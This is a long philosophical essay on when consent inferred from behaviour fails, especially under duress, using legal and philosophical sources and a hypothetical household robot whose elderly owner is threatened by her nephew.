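# Duress and other cases where consent should not be inferred from behaviour

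## What inferred consent is and why a robot would rely on it

Consent is a person's permission for someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong them, such as touching them, entering their home or taking their belongings. People give it in speech, in writing and, very often, through their behaviour alone. For example, a diner leans back so that the waiter can reach the plate, or a patient rolls up a sleeve. An observer relies on inferred consent when they conclude from such behaviour, and from the setting, that the person has given permission. This conclusion is usually right. The clearest case in which it is wrong is duress, when a threat forces a person's choice. Someone under duress may nod, sign or say yes and still not give permission.

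A robot that shares a house with people would have to draw such conclusions constantly. In 2019 Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), sketched a household robot that acts only with its owner's informed consent, which means it must be confident that the owner wants something done and understands the consequences. He proposed this as a possible alternative to designs in which a machine learns what people value and then works to maximise it. Part of the motivation was a thought experiment about a golem that would prefer to die but sincerely believes that it loves life. A machine designed to satisfy the golem's deeper preference might kill it. Demski thought that respect for the golem's autonomy rules this out, though one could talk with the golem about what it wants.

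When first unboxed, the robot does nothing except watch its owner. It has to watch in order to infer consent, but the watching itself also needs consent. Demski answers that prominent warnings on the packaging make it very probable that the buyer knows about the watching and accepts it. If the robot concludes that the buyer does not understand, it may shut itself off. It then waits until it is confident that the owner has read the instruction booklet, which recommends that the owner begin by explicitly consenting to discuss what commands mean. If the owner skips this step, the robot will often fail to act and give no reason. Another recommended command opens a broader conversation about what the owner likes and where they struggle. Even then, the robot does not ask about the owner's private life, because people who agree to talk about chores do not expect such questions.

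Demski thinks that requiring explicit consent for everything a robot does, though a simpler rule, is so impractical that it hardly means anything. A robot that knows its owner takes cream in coffee should add it without asking. Applied strictly, the rule would require the owner to approve every motor command, since a request for coffee doesn't mention the movements needed to make it. The rule would also give undeserved priority to the dictionary meanings of words, when a glance can communicate enough in the right context. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) reached a similar view from robotics in *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, that an elder-care robot that sought approval for each movement would burden the person it was meant to help.

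Demski grants that explicit consent carries a much lower risk of misunderstanding, which is one reason people insist on it when a lot is at stake. His robot could pour the cream on inferred consent and still ask before parting with money. But even when the robot asks, a person can say yes without consenting. Demski gives the example of duress. If someone has forced a person to say yes, the robot should not infer consent from that answer.

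He also proposed what he called a very rough definition, on which a person gives informed consent to something if they want it and understand what will follow once the AI does it. They consent to a range of plans the AI might carry out, each with its own probability, more than to a single act. An owner who sends the robot for bananas, with no particular route in mind, approves a range of possible trips to the shop. The owner doesn't need to foresee every effect. Any walk to the shop will change the weather somewhere months later, and the owner's consent still holds. But it would not cover a walk in which the robot chose every step to set off hurricanes and wreck the economy.

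The definition requires wanting and understanding, and a person under threat can have both. Someone with a knife at their throat wants to hand over the wallet and knows what will happen to the money. Read literally, the definition would therefore count a robbery as informed consent, which contradicts Demski's remark about duress. It needs a further condition about why the person wants it. Demski concedes that the robot must already infer what people believe (for the "informed" part) and what they want (for the "consent" part), and that this brings back most of the difficulties of learning human values.

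### The legal categories

Sarathy and his co-authors, then at Tufts University, looked to the law for more precise terms. They chose the law of intentional torts, which are deliberate civil wrongs such as battery and false imprisonment, because it covers a wide range of conduct between people who have signed no contract. Their scheme draws on *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law* by the law professor Kenneth Simons, who was chief reporter for the American Law Institute's restatement of this area, a systematic account of what US courts hold.

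Actual consent is a person's willingness to permit the act. It is express when the person puts it into words, such as "You may take my plate," and inferred when an observer gathers it from what the person does. The two can overlap. Sarathy and colleagues illustrate inferred consent with a diner who holds out her glass and asks for water, which already includes a spoken request. Their robot waiter is a clearer example. Few customers ask the waiter to clear the table. They lay the knife and fork together, push the plate away a little, or sit back as the waiter comes near. These cues can mislead, since a customer may set the cutlery in the "finished" position by accident, and a waiter that misses the hand reaching back for the fork will take a plate the customer is still eating from.

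In their preprint, Sarathy and colleagues sort the cues by what they do. Some grant consent and others deny it. A diner who covers the glass and says "not yet" withholds consent for the moment, and the waiter may come back later. A diner can also revoke earlier consent or attach a condition, such as accepting a refill only if the wine is a particular Malbec. Each cue also applies to a particular action. When the head waiter of an expensive restaurant asks a guest "May I?" and the guest extends his arms, the guest has agreed to have his coat taken off but not to a body search, though at an airport the same gesture might mean he agrees to be searched.

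Consent is apparent when a person does not consent but an observer reasonably believes that they do. Simons illustrates this with a scene from *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, a Massachusetts case of 1891. Passengers leaving a ship learn that they need a vaccination to enter the United States. One of them tells a friend that she is unwilling, but she stands in the line and holds out her arm, and the ship's nurse vaccinates her. The nurse is not liable, but Simons holds that someone who did not consent has still been wronged, as a person is wronged by a stranger who hits them in reasonable but mistaken self-defence. If a robot acts on apparent consent, its designer may likewise not be at fault, but the owner has still been subjected to something she did not consent to.

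With presumed consent, the observer knows that the person has not consented but reasonably believes they would if asked. For example, a passer-by shoves a child out of the path of a car, or a camper lays a sleeping bag over a friend who has fallen asleep and begun to shiver. The actor needs some justification for not asking. Custom can supply it when the contact is trivial, such as tapping a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions. Cream in the coffee may be a borderline case. An owner who pictured the cream when ordering was willing to have it, but one who gave it no thought would have agreed if asked. Demski's phrase "inferred consent" covers both. The difference does not matter for cream, but it does for anything more serious, because a robot in the same room as its owner can nearly always ask.

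The last kind is constructive consent, also known as consent implied in law, where a court treats a person as consenting despite their open objection. The robotics paper gives the example of a police officer who keeps a driver at the scene of an accident although the driver demands to leave. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, in a 2019 draft, advises courts to stop using the category and to name the real ground, such as necessity or self-defence. It is almost as critical of the looser phrase "implied consent", which some courts apply to any effective consent that nobody put into words. In the abstract of a new article, which LexBlog (2026) reproduced in July, Simons wants constructive consent "jettisoned entirely". A robot's designer has at least as good a reason to leave it out, since it would let the robot override a spoken refusal and record it as consent. If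 a robot must sometimes act against an objection, for instance to stop someone walking into a fire, its designer should state the actual justification rather than call it consent.

The other categories have lasted. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on how consent weakens as it passes between machines, begins its survey of consent in robotics with this mapping.

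### Willingness and its signs

The vaccination case distinguishes an outward sign, such as an arm held out, a plate pushed away or a spoken yes, from willingness, the state of mind of accepting that the act be done. The two usually occur together. Simons offers a test to tell them apart. Suppose that afterwards the person takes a reliable truth serum and says whether they were willing, at the time, to permit the act. If they say yes, they actually consented. If they say no, but a reasonable observer would have thought they were willing, the consent was only apparent.

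Consent requires only willingness, so a person can consent reluctantly. A host who invites a dull acquaintance to dinner out of duty, hoping that he will decline, still consents to his coming, and people consent to dental work they would rather avoid. Sarathy and colleagues describe a taxi passenger who says nothing while the driver takes a route through a part of town that she associates with an old trauma, though she may look away from the window or close her eyes. The driver could probably defend himself legally, but they think he ought to notice her discomfort and try another route. A robot could likewise offer an alternative to an owner who agrees without enthusiasm.

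Philosophers dispute whether consent consists only of willingness. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, says that consent is the state of mind of waiving one's objection to an act, and that outward signs are only evidence of it. John Kleinig, whom Hurtig cites for a strong version of the opposing view, says that nothing changes morally between two people until one of them has communicated. Many writers require both the state of mind and the communication. Goodin (2024), in *Consent as an act of commitment*, rejects all these answers and holds that consent consists of two acts, one inward and one outward. *Permissive consent* argues that nobody can complete an act of consent in the mind alone.

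The views give different answers in some unusual cases. Simons imagines an escape artist who has announced that anyone may punch him in the stomach at a certain time and place. A jealous magician who hasn't heard the announcement happens to come by then and punches him. If consent is a state of mind, the magician has behaved badly but has not wronged the man. Simons accepts this for torts, though he allows that contract law may need a communicative view, since people rely on the public terms of a bargain. A robot gains little from choosing between the views, because it can learn about a person's state of mind only through signs. Under any of these theories, it must wait for a sign and still ask whether the consent is valid.

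### When a willing yes is not valid

Suppose Ada, an older woman who lives alone, owns a home robot that keeps her bank card and hands it over when she tells it to. One afternoon her nephew stands beside her and asks for the card. The robot asks Ada whether it should hand it over, and she says, "Yes, give it to him." She is of sound mind and knows that her nephew has the PIN and can empty the account. The robot did not hear their earlier conversation. Ada may have asked her nephew to do her shopping, or he may have told her in the hallway that he would hurt her if she refused him the card. The robot hears the same answer in both cases.

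In the second version the nephew uses coercion, which means he gets Ada to do something by threatening her. Duress is the situation this puts her in. Being under duress differs from having your body moved by force. RVCC's *Real Assent*, a textbook chapter on American contract law, quotes the rule that physically compelled conduct does not work as a sign of assent. If the nephew had seized Ada's hand and pressed her thumb to a scanner, the robot would have had a sign only from him. Under the threat, Ada did give a sign of assent, because she spoke the words herself and meant the robot to act on them.

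Ada was also willing, in the thin sense that the word has here. Simons's truth serum would not expose the problem, because if someone gave it to Ada and asked whether she had been willing for the robot to hand over the card, she could truthfully say yes, since she preferred that to a beating. Simons recognises this in a footnote about a person who permits sex to avoid immediate force. He suggests that the clearest description is that the person assents, but in circumstances so coercive that the assent falls short of legally effective consent. So a robot could read Ada's face and voice flawlessly, correctly conclude that she wanted the card handed over, and still not have permission to do it.

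Her consent is not valid. Valid consent succeeds in giving permission because it is voluntary, informed and given by someone able to decide. Whether Ada spoke and whether she was willing are matters of fact, but the validity of her consent also depends on a standard for which threats, gaps in knowledge and impairments ought to count. In a review of a book by the law professor Peter Westen, Hurd praises him for separating these factual and normative components and for showing how courts that confuse them reach unjust judgments.

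The standard for valid consent is broadly similar across sources. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, an encyclopedia entry, asks how informed, free and competent the person must be. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes quoted in a Lumen Learning course text, disqualifies consent induced by force, duress or deception, and consent from people who are manifestly unable to judge because of youth, mental disease or intoxication. Some authors add further conditions. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, says that undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage also make consent involuntary, and that consent binds only if its content is acceptable, so an agreement to become a slave is void even if someone makes it freely.

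Robots make it somewhat harder to meet the requirement that consent be informed. Berzuk (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, asks whether people can be adequately informed about a machine whose smiles and hesitations trigger the instincts people use with one another. Ada's case is deliberately simpler. She can decide, and she knows what will happen. Only voluntariness is missing, because her nephew had no right to make a beating the consequence of refusing.

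The robot's role complicates the case, because it received Ada's yes but threatened nobody. In relation to the robot, this is third-party duress, in which the threat comes from someone other than the one who receives the consent, although it is ordinary duress in relation to the nephew, who gets the money. The legal rules in this area mainly address ordinary duress. The duress entry in the American Law Institute's commentary on actual consent, for example, is headed "Duress caused by the actor".

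## Why agreement under duress gives no permission

Ada's robot should not treat her yes as permission, for two reasons. First, her nephew has threatened to hurt her if she refuses, so she would probably say yes whether or not she wanted him to have the card, and the robot learns very little about what she wants from her answer. Second, even if the robot knew exactly what Ada had decided and why, a decision that her nephew forced out of her would not entitle him to her money.

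A coerced yes is usually weak evidence of what the person wants, and it also gives no permission. Most people don't need to separate these two problems, but a robot's designer does, because only the first has a technical remedy. The robot could gather better evidence by asking again, watching the person's face more closely or taking their pulse, but none of this would give it permission.

Calling her agreement weak evidence is a little misleading. It is excellent evidence that she wants her nephew to get the card while the threat is in place, but poor evidence that she would want this without the threat. The evidential argument therefore works only if we assume that what she would want without the threat is what matters, and that assumption is already a claim about permission.

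The two arguments also lead to different conclusions when the threat seems to have changed nothing. Sullivan and Simester, in *Consent in Modern Criminal Law*, discuss *Barton v Armstrong*, in which a man signed a contract after the other party had threatened to kill him. He would apparently have signed anyway, out of commercial necessity, but the court still held that he could have the contract set aside. They point out that this has a drawback, because the threat took away the victim's power to make a fully binding contract, even if he wanted one.

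In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty (2019) leans toward the opposite view. Suppose you have decided that your sister can stay in your spare room, and someone else then threatens to punish you if you change your mind. If the threat plays no part in your decision, Dougherty thinks your consent can still be valid and your sister does you no wrong by staying. His reasoning seems to cover the contract too. But the sister is innocent, whereas the man who made the threat in the contract case wanted to enforce the deal, and a court has good reason to refuse him. Even if Ada had lent her nephew the card every Friday for years, a robot would be unwise to infer that she would have agreed without the threat, because a nephew who threatens her may want the card for more than the shopping.

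### What Demski's definition leaves out

A robbery victim meets Demski's definition of informed consent, because she wants to hand over the wallet and knows what will follow. But the definition leaves out the alternative. She wants to hand over the wallet only because she would otherwise be stabbed, and she would prefer to keep it and walk home.

Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, builds a theory on this observation. He thinks people always consent to one thing rather than another, even if they don't state the alternative. Preferences work the same way. Someone with toothache would rather go to the dentist than go on suffering, but would prefer to have no toothache at all. The same act of consent can therefore be valid relative to one alternative but not another. To find the alternative that matters morally, Enoch asks which options the other party owed the person.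 The robber owed the victim the option of keeping her wallet and staying unhurt, and she never agreed to give up the wallet rather than take that option.

Demski's definition could incorporate this. A person would consent to something if they accept it over the options they are entitled to from the recipient of the consent, and understand what each would involve. "Accept" is better than "want" here because, as Enoch notes, you can let a friend drive your car without wanting her to.

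The amendment gives the right answer about the robbery, but to apply it, the robot needs some standard for what people owe one another. Demski wanted the robot to work from what people believe and want. What Ada's nephew owes her is neither a belief nor a desire, and even a complete and accurate model of her mind would not include it. The robot needs the same standard to tell a threat from an offer.

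The amended definition would also miss pressure that shapes a person's preferences. A threat changes her options but leaves her preferences as they were. Enoch points out that the victim in his example would have preferred paying to a beating even before he met the man who threatened him. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, suggests that consent can be less than fully effective when strong social pressure, arising from injustice, has shaped what the person genuinely prefers. Such a person might make the same choice even with every option open to her, so comparing the alternatives would reveal nothing wrong.

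### The overborne will

An older and more intuitive explanation is that the coercer overpowers the victim's will and substitutes his own, so the decision is no longer really hers. Stephen White, in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (2015), calls this perhaps the most natural explanation, but worries that it may explain nothing. If we call a choice unfree only because someone coerced it, we have merely said that coercion is wrong because it is coercive. The explanation needs an account of freedom that doesn't already mention coercion.

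Two cases from Dougherty make such an account hard to find. A nightclub owner in desperate financial trouble has to decide whether to let an unfashionable customer into the VIP area. In one version, the customer says he will stop coming if he is refused, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In the other, he says he will spread false rumours if he is refused, which would also cost it $1,000. The owner lets him in. Dougherty holds that the owner's consent is valid in the first version and invalid in the second, although the loss and the desperation are the same. Examining the owner's state of mind would not reveal the difference.

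Sullivan and Simester reach a similar conclusion from criminal law. They argue that assent under duress is still a choice. For example, soldiers who conclude that their position is hopeless and decide to walk out in the morning with a white flag have thought through their surrender. Sullivan and Simester therefore object when courts suggest that a person fails to consent only if she has no free will left, because this test allows too much exploitation.

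Sullivan and Simester's example is the English case of *R v Jheeta*. A man sent a woman text messages that appeared to come from the police, warning her that if she ended their relationship, he was likely to kill himself and she could then be fined. She agreed to have sex with him. Nobody compelled her, but the jury found that she had not consented, and the Court of Appeal upheld the verdict. Sullivan and Simester think the jury reached the right verdict and was right to consider the man's conduct as well as the woman's state of mind.

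More refined versions of the overborne-will theory also face objections. Harry Frankfurt argued that victims of coercion act on a motive that they do not want to act on. Dougherty reports the reply, from White and the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, that a victim usually does endorse her desire to comply, given her situation. Heidi Hurd proposes that duress excuses people from responsibility for consenting. Dougherty answers that if you set off a fire alarm because someone will otherwise smash your foot, you are still responsible for the alarm, though you did nothing wrong. Enoch adds that a victim can be proud of having handled a threat well, which would make no sense if the decision were not her own.

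The robot therefore shouldn't use visible distress to test whether agreement is valid. Some victims panic, but others, perhaps including Ada, calmly decide that their savings aren't worth a broken wrist. A robot that looked only for signs of a broken will would accept her agreement as valid because she had stayed calm.

### Missing options and legitimate complaints

*The Possibility of Choice* (Pallikkathayil 2011) offers an explanation that does not depend on the victim's mental state. As Dougherty presents it, coercion invalidates consent because it removes an option that the person is entitled to have while deciding. Ada can still refuse her nephew, or she can avoid a beating, but he has removed the option of doing both, which she has a right to have.

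This explanation also applies when the threat is to somebody else. Dougherty imagines a terrorist who will blow up a city centre unless a farmer lets the terrorist pinch him. The explosion would not violate the farmer's rights, but the farmer is entitled to decide who pinches him without a bomb depending on his answer. So Ada's agreement would be no more valid if her nephew had threatened her neighbour or her cat.

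Dougherty's own account starts from what the victim could say afterwards. Suppose a bully pinches someone after threatening to smash his glasses if he refuses. The victim complains about the pinch. The bully replies that he had consent. The victim can answer that he consented only because of the threat, and that making the threat was itself a wrong against him. This answer defeats the bully's reply, so the original complaint stands. Dougherty turns the exchange into what he calls the Complaint Principle, which has three conditions:

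- the person consents only because someone has attached a penalty to refusing;
- the person has a legitimate complaint against whoever attached it;
- the complaint is about how the penalty changes their incentives to refuse.

When all three conditions hold, the consent is invalid unless an exception applies. The last condition excludes irrelevant wrongs. If the customer threatening to boycott the club is the owner's spouse, and the threat humiliates the owner in public, the owner has a real grievance about the humiliation, but the consent is still valid.

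The threatener's motives don't matter on this account. Dougherty describes a man who knows that he will lose control and smash someone's glasses unless she lets him pinch her, and who warns her out of concern for her. Her consent is still invalid. An excuse doesn't make consent valid either. If a loan shark had threatened to kill Ada's nephew unless he got the card, the nephew might even be justified in threatening her, but she would still have a complaint about the threat, and her agreement would still not give him permission.

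Dougherty's explanation of why coerced consent is invalid assumes that the coercion was wrong, which invites an obvious objection. He accepts that he is relying on a general theory of wrongful threats to explain when coercion is wrong. But he denies that his account is circular, because whether it is wrong to make a threat and whether the resulting consent creates a permission are different questions. That seems fair, though it makes his principle only as clear as our judgements about which complaints are legitimate. His 2024 book, *Consent under Duress*, extends the inquiry to minor threats, natural causes, social norms and threats that exist only in the victim's mind.

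### When the threat comes from someone else

Because the robot has not threatened Ada, it can still act on some of what she agrees to while her nephew is a danger to her. Suppose he storms out, promising to come back that night and beat her up, and she asks the robot to pay a locksmith. She would never have agreed to the bill without the threat, but if the robot refused to pay because her consent was coerced, her locks would stay unchanged.

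Enoch sets out the puzzle with a similar case. A man under threat of a beating hires a bodyguard. He agrees to the fee because of the threat, but the bodyguard is plainly entitled to the money. In a less clear case, the threatener orders the man to pay an uninvolved bystander, who accepts without knowing why. Enoch inclines to think that this consent is valid too. But if the threat had destroyed the man's power to consent, he could not have given consent to anyone. The puzzle matters because much ordinary consent is given against a background of injustice. If any injustice in the causes of an agreement invalidated it, hardly any agreement would be valid.

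The puzzle counts against Pallikkathayil's explanation. Dougherty credits the objection to the philosopher Hallie Liberto and gives his own version, in which a bully threatens to smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. The bystander cannot stop the bully, and the woman asks the bystander to smash the teapot. She is entitled to keep both and has been denied that option, but it seems clear that the bystander does not wrong her by doing as she asks. In *Coercion, Consent, and the Mechanistic Question*, Liberto (2021) uses the term "moral debilitation" for the idea that coercion makes a person unable to grant the permission at all, and argues that coercion rarely has this effect.

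Several philosophers respond by looking at the person who receives the consent. Kiener (2021) holds that coercion invalidates consent only if the consent was "obtained by" coercion. If coercion "merely motivated" it, the consent may still be valid. The recipient's behaviour determines which has happened. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, holds that the consent is valid if the recipient gives the consenter every option he owes her and none that he has a duty to withhold because it would reduce her autonomy.

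Enoch thinks that views like Kiener's get the cases right but don't explain why consent can be valid towards the bodyguard and invalid towards the threatener. He answers that the victim is entitled to different things from each of them. The threatener owes the victim freedom from the threat, but the bodyguard does not. So when the victim deals with the bodyguard, the threat is part of the background, like bad weather, and the relevant choice is between paying for protection and going without.

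#### The surgeon who does not know

Suppose a woman agrees to give her brother a kidney because her family will beat her if she refuses. The surgeon knows nothing about the threat. He properly asks for her consent, and she signs.

Joseph Millum's 2014 paper *Consent Under Pressure*, an early treatment of this puzzle, takes the strict view. According to Enoch, Millum objects to threats because the person who makes them takes control of the victim's decision. *Consenting Under Coercion* (Bajaj and Tomlin, 2023) attributes to him the view that consent given under a third party's threat can be invalid even where acting on it is permissible. On that view, the surgeon may be blameless but has operated without valid consent, much as the ship's nurse did when she vaccinated the unwilling passenger. Enoch, by contrast, thinks the woman's consent is valid with respect to a surgeon who does not know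 about the threat, because he is not responsible to her for how her family behaves. Gerver's test would probably give the same answer, unless the surgeon neglected a duty to speak to her alone.

It matters a great deal whether the surgeon knows about the threat. Enoch considers a bystander who accepts money from a victim, knowing that the victim is handing it over under threat. The bystander could take the money to keep the victim safe and give it back once the danger has passed. If this is no great burden, he owes it to the victim to do so. The victim never agreed to let him keep the money rather than look after it, so he isn't entitled to it. A surgeon cannot look after a kidney and return it later, but if he knew that the family was threatening the woman, he could tell them that she was not a suitable donor. Because he could offer her this alternative, her agreement to have the operation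 rather than a beating would no longer settle whether he may operate.

The same reasoning applies to Ada's robot. If it does not know about the threat and has not ignored any obvious sign of one, then on Enoch's account it could rely on her yes, though her nephew would still get no right to the money. If the robot knows about the threat, Ada is entitled to whatever protection it can give her without making her situation worse, and saying yes does not waive that protection. Enoch adds that consent is invalid towards anyone who is working with the threatener, which should concern the designer of a robot that takes orders from both Ada and her nephew.

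#### Whether the threat is aimed at the act or at the yes

What the threatener demands also matters. Dougherty varies the crockery case so that the bully will smash a man's glasses unless the man asks a stranger to pinch him. The request alone saves the glasses, so the man doesn't want the pinch, and the stranger, who knows all this, would wrong him by going ahead. The woman with the teapot, by contrast, wants the bystander to smash it because she will otherwise lose the vase.

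Dougherty adds an exception to the Complaint Principle to accommodate both verdicts. A person under duress can give valid consent by sincerely authorising someone else to act on her behalf, if the person she authorises cannot control the circumstances. The exception never applies to the threatener, because he controls the threat and the victim would have him withdraw it if she could direct his behaviour.

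Ada's nephew wants the card and won't be satisfied until he has it. If the robot cannot protect her, her instruction to hand it over may well be a sincere authorisation. But if the robot could safely summon help, her words would not count as a sincere authorisation, because the circumstances would not be entirely beyond its control. Suppose instead that he makes her tell the robot, "Give him the card whenever he asks," and then goes home satisfied. Saying the words has made her safe for now, and the robot has no permission to follow the instruction next week.

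Bajaj and Tomlin doubt that sincere requests can matter so much. In ordinary life a grudging yes is enough. If a visitor asks to come in and the householder coldly replies "If you must", the visitor has permission, even though the householder would rather he stayed away. Bajaj and Tomlin see no reason why a third party's threat should make a sincere wish necessary for consent. They think Dougherty has confused removing an objection to an act, which is what consent does, with giving a reason to perform it.

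Bajaj and Tomlin's alternative is that severe coercion leaves consent partly valid. This weakens the other person's duty not to act but doesn't remove it, so he also needs a strong independent reason to act. In their central cases, a third party threatens to kill a woman, and a man overhears the threat. If she will die unless she has sex with him, and she agrees, they hold that he may go ahead, because saving her life outweighs the weakened duty. If she only has to say yes to survive, they hold that he must not touch her, because saying it has already saved her. Even in the first case, they think he wrongs her and should regret it. They think it would be insulting to describe what happened to her as fully consensual sex, and they object to any view, including Gerver's and Dougherty's, on which her consent was fully valid.

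This is persuasive for sex and would be for surgery. It is less persuasive for the teapot, because it seems excessive to say that the bystander wronged the owner by doing exactly what she asked. The locksmith is also a difficulty, because he seems to have Ada's full consent to charge her. Bajaj and Tomlin could reply that nobody is coercing her into hiring him. The threat gives her a reason to want a new lock, but her nephew didn't demand one.

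Partial validity is attractive in practice because, on this view, Ada's yes is never enough on its own once the robot knows about the threat. The robot must also have a reason to think that handing over the card will protect her. It may have no such reason if her nephew is shouting through a locked door and the police are already on the stairs.

### What a coerced choice still does

Invalid consent has a moral effect that silence does not. On Bajaj and Tomlin's view, if the woman in their first case had refused, the man would have had to leave her alone, even though she would have died. Her agreement weakens that duty, which otherwise keeps its full strength. So if Ada tells the robot to keep the card and take the consequences, the robot should not overrule her just because it calculates that a beating is worse than an empty account.

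If Ada chooses to give up the card, that choice also deserves weight. Before he settled on the authorisation exception, Dougherty considered a simpler explanation of the teapot case, that the owner's consent is invalid but the bystander still acts permissibly. He compared the owner to a badly intoxicated patient who urgently needs medical care and cannot validly consent. The doctor may still act in the patient's interests, guided by whatever is known of her wishes. Likewise, the owner's request shows which loss she considers the lesser evil. Ada knows things that the robot does not, such as whether her nephew carries out his threats and how much the money means to her.

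Ada's choice also gives her some control over what happens. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, distinguishes two kinds of control that consent can provide: control over what other people do, and control over whether they wrong you by doing it. Under the threat, Ada keeps a little of the first kind, since the robot will respond to what she says. She has lost the second kind over her nephew, because nothing she says at that moment can give him permission to take the money.

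Healey argues that, at least in close relationships, people want more from consent than either kind of control. They also want others to be guided by their decisions. He imagines a wife who can raise a physical barrier whenever her husband tries to have sex with her against her will. She has complete control over what happens, but if she has to use the barrier, something is badly wrong with the marriage. The argument is about relationships between people, and a household robot may not have a relationship with its owner. But it suggests a reason for the robot to be guided by Ada's choice even when its own estimate of her interests would have led it to do the same thing.

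A coerced yes can also affect how serious a wrong is, without giving the coercer permission. Enoch illustrates the general point with boxing. Even if the sport is so harmful that boxers do wrong by hitting each other, a punch in the ring is much less serious than one thrown at a stranger in the street, because the boxers agreed to fight. Bajaj and Tomlin cite later work by Dougherty that uses degrees of validity to explain why some wrongs are graver than others when the coercer himself receives the consent.

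The difference still matters after the danger has passed. In Enoch's bodyguard case, the victim can sue the man who threatened him for the bodyguard's fee, and the man cannot defend himself by saying that the victim agreed to pay it. Ada may also want her money back. If the robot handed over the card to spare her a beating, it should record in its log that she chose this under threat. Recording only "owner consented" would help her nephew's lawyer contest her claim.

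## How to decide which pressures count as duress

A threatened beating is clearly duress, but most pressure is harder to classify. Ada's nephew might say that he will stop visiting or report her for driving without a licence unless she lends him the card, or he might offer to pay her heating bill if she lets him use the account. Each remark gives her a new reason to say yes. If every such reason invalidated consent, people could hardly bargain or do each other favours, so the robot needs a way to tell which reasons do.

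### Threats, offers and the baseline

Modern discussion of coercion begins with Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified list of his conditions. Under these conditions, Ada's nephew coerces her if he wants to keep her from refusing and tells her he will do something that makes refusing less attractive than agreeing, and if she believes him and gives in partly to make him less likely to do it. If she defies him, or hands over the card only because she pities him, he has only attempted coercion.

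An offer can meet nearly all of these conditions. A threat and an offer have the same logical form, since in both one person will do something if and only if the other does something. In the encyclopedia's example, a robber in an alley and a drug company could both say "your money or your life", though the company might be offering a cure.

We can distinguish threats from offers by comparing the proposal with a baseline situation. A proposal is a threat if the outcome that the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it isn't. A robber makes a threat because a victim who keeps her wallet gets hurt, whereas people can normally keep their wallets without being hurt. A travel agent makes an offer because a customer who doesn't pay gets no holiday, which is how things normally stand. Some proposals contain both a reward and a penalty. This method would count the nephew's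 proposal as a threat if he said he would buy Ada a new television if she agreed and smash the old one if she refused.

The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Nozick described it as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "expected" can mean either predicted or morally owed. He showed that the two can differ. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave does. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what would normally happen, because the slave would otherwise be beaten anyway, but it is a threat if the baseline is what he is entitled to, because nobody may beat him at all. Kiener adds in *Coercion* that he is also entitled not to be a slave.

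A household robot could easily make the wrong choice here, because it learns what is normal by watching. If Ada's nephew hits her most Fridays, the robot will learn to predict it. If he says one Friday that he will leave her alone in return for the card, a robot that used its predictions as the baseline would classify this as a generous offer. It would become more confident in this mistake the longer the abuse went on.

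Judging a proposal against what the person expected can also make an offer look like a threat. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, reports Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they had come to expect, yet has only made them a poorer offer.

Nozick's own solution, when the two baselines diverge, was to use the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the owner has threatened him. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only when the baselines diverge, and proposed that they should always decide. But people would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a company seems to coerce its customers when it warns them to pay their bills or lose their supply. It is better to judge by what people are entitled to. This standard gives the right answer about the slave, the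 merchant and the electricity company, and Demski's definition turned out to require it too.

### Wertheimer's two-part test

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) built the most influential test on this standard. He surveyed how American and other common-law courts treat contracts, plea bargains, blackmail, searches and medical procedures. He concluded that a proposal is coercive if it meets two requirements. The proposer must indicate that, if the other person refuses, he will make her worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights. She must also have no reasonable choice but to give in.

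The requirement that a threat leave no reasonable choice excludes trivial threats. If the nephew threatens to hide Ada's slippers unless the robot makes him a sandwich, the threatened wrong is small, and Ada can still validly agree to the sandwich. Whether a threat meets the requirement also depends on what the threatener demands. A threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, though it would not entitle them to commit murder.

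Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, think this requirement is a mistake if it means that refusing must be unreasonable. They argue that the example of armed robbery has misled people, because refusing a robber is far worse than complying. In their example, a manufacturer urgently needs a machine part to fulfil a government contract, and its regular supplier demands five times the usual price. Paying or missing the deadline would be ruinous. The manufacturer could reasonably choose either, but Kiener and Patterson regard the supplier's conduct as plainly coercive.

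The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguishes coercive pressure from coercive burden. Pressure is the difference between the cost of refusing and the cost of complying, and burden is their sum. If refusal would cost a manufacturer 10 and compliance 9, the pressure is only 1 but the burden is 19. Someone with two terrible options can therefore be under little pressure, in this sense, and still be a victim of coercion.

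The point is sound, although the example is doubtful. If the supplier hadn't already promised to deliver at the old price, it may have owed the manufacturer nothing, and so made an ugly offer rather than a threat. A clearer example would be Ada's nephew threatening to burn her late husband's letters unless she gives him her savings. She could reasonably choose to keep either. If she gives up the savings, it would be strange to call her consent valid just because refusing would also have been reasonable.

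American courts strictly apply a similar requirement to economic duress. Kiener and Patterson describe decisions in which courts held that suing, borrowing elsewhere or consulting a lawyer was a reasonable alternative. They defend this as a division of responsibility, in which people must use other legitimate protections before asking a court to release them from a contract. That makes sense for a court reviewing a deal afterwards, but it makes much less sense for a robot to discount the pressure on Ada because she could have phoned a solicitor while her nephew stood over her. The robot should use the requirement only to exclude threats that are trivial compared with what she is agreeing to.

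### Necessity, poverty and generous offers

A patient who will die without surgery has no reasonable alternative, but she can still consent to it. Nobody has threatened her, and the surgeon is not responsible for her illness. Wertheimer explains that we should want this result because, if we had cancer, we would want to be able to authorise the treatment. A rule that desperate circumstances invalidate consent would take this power from the people who need it most.

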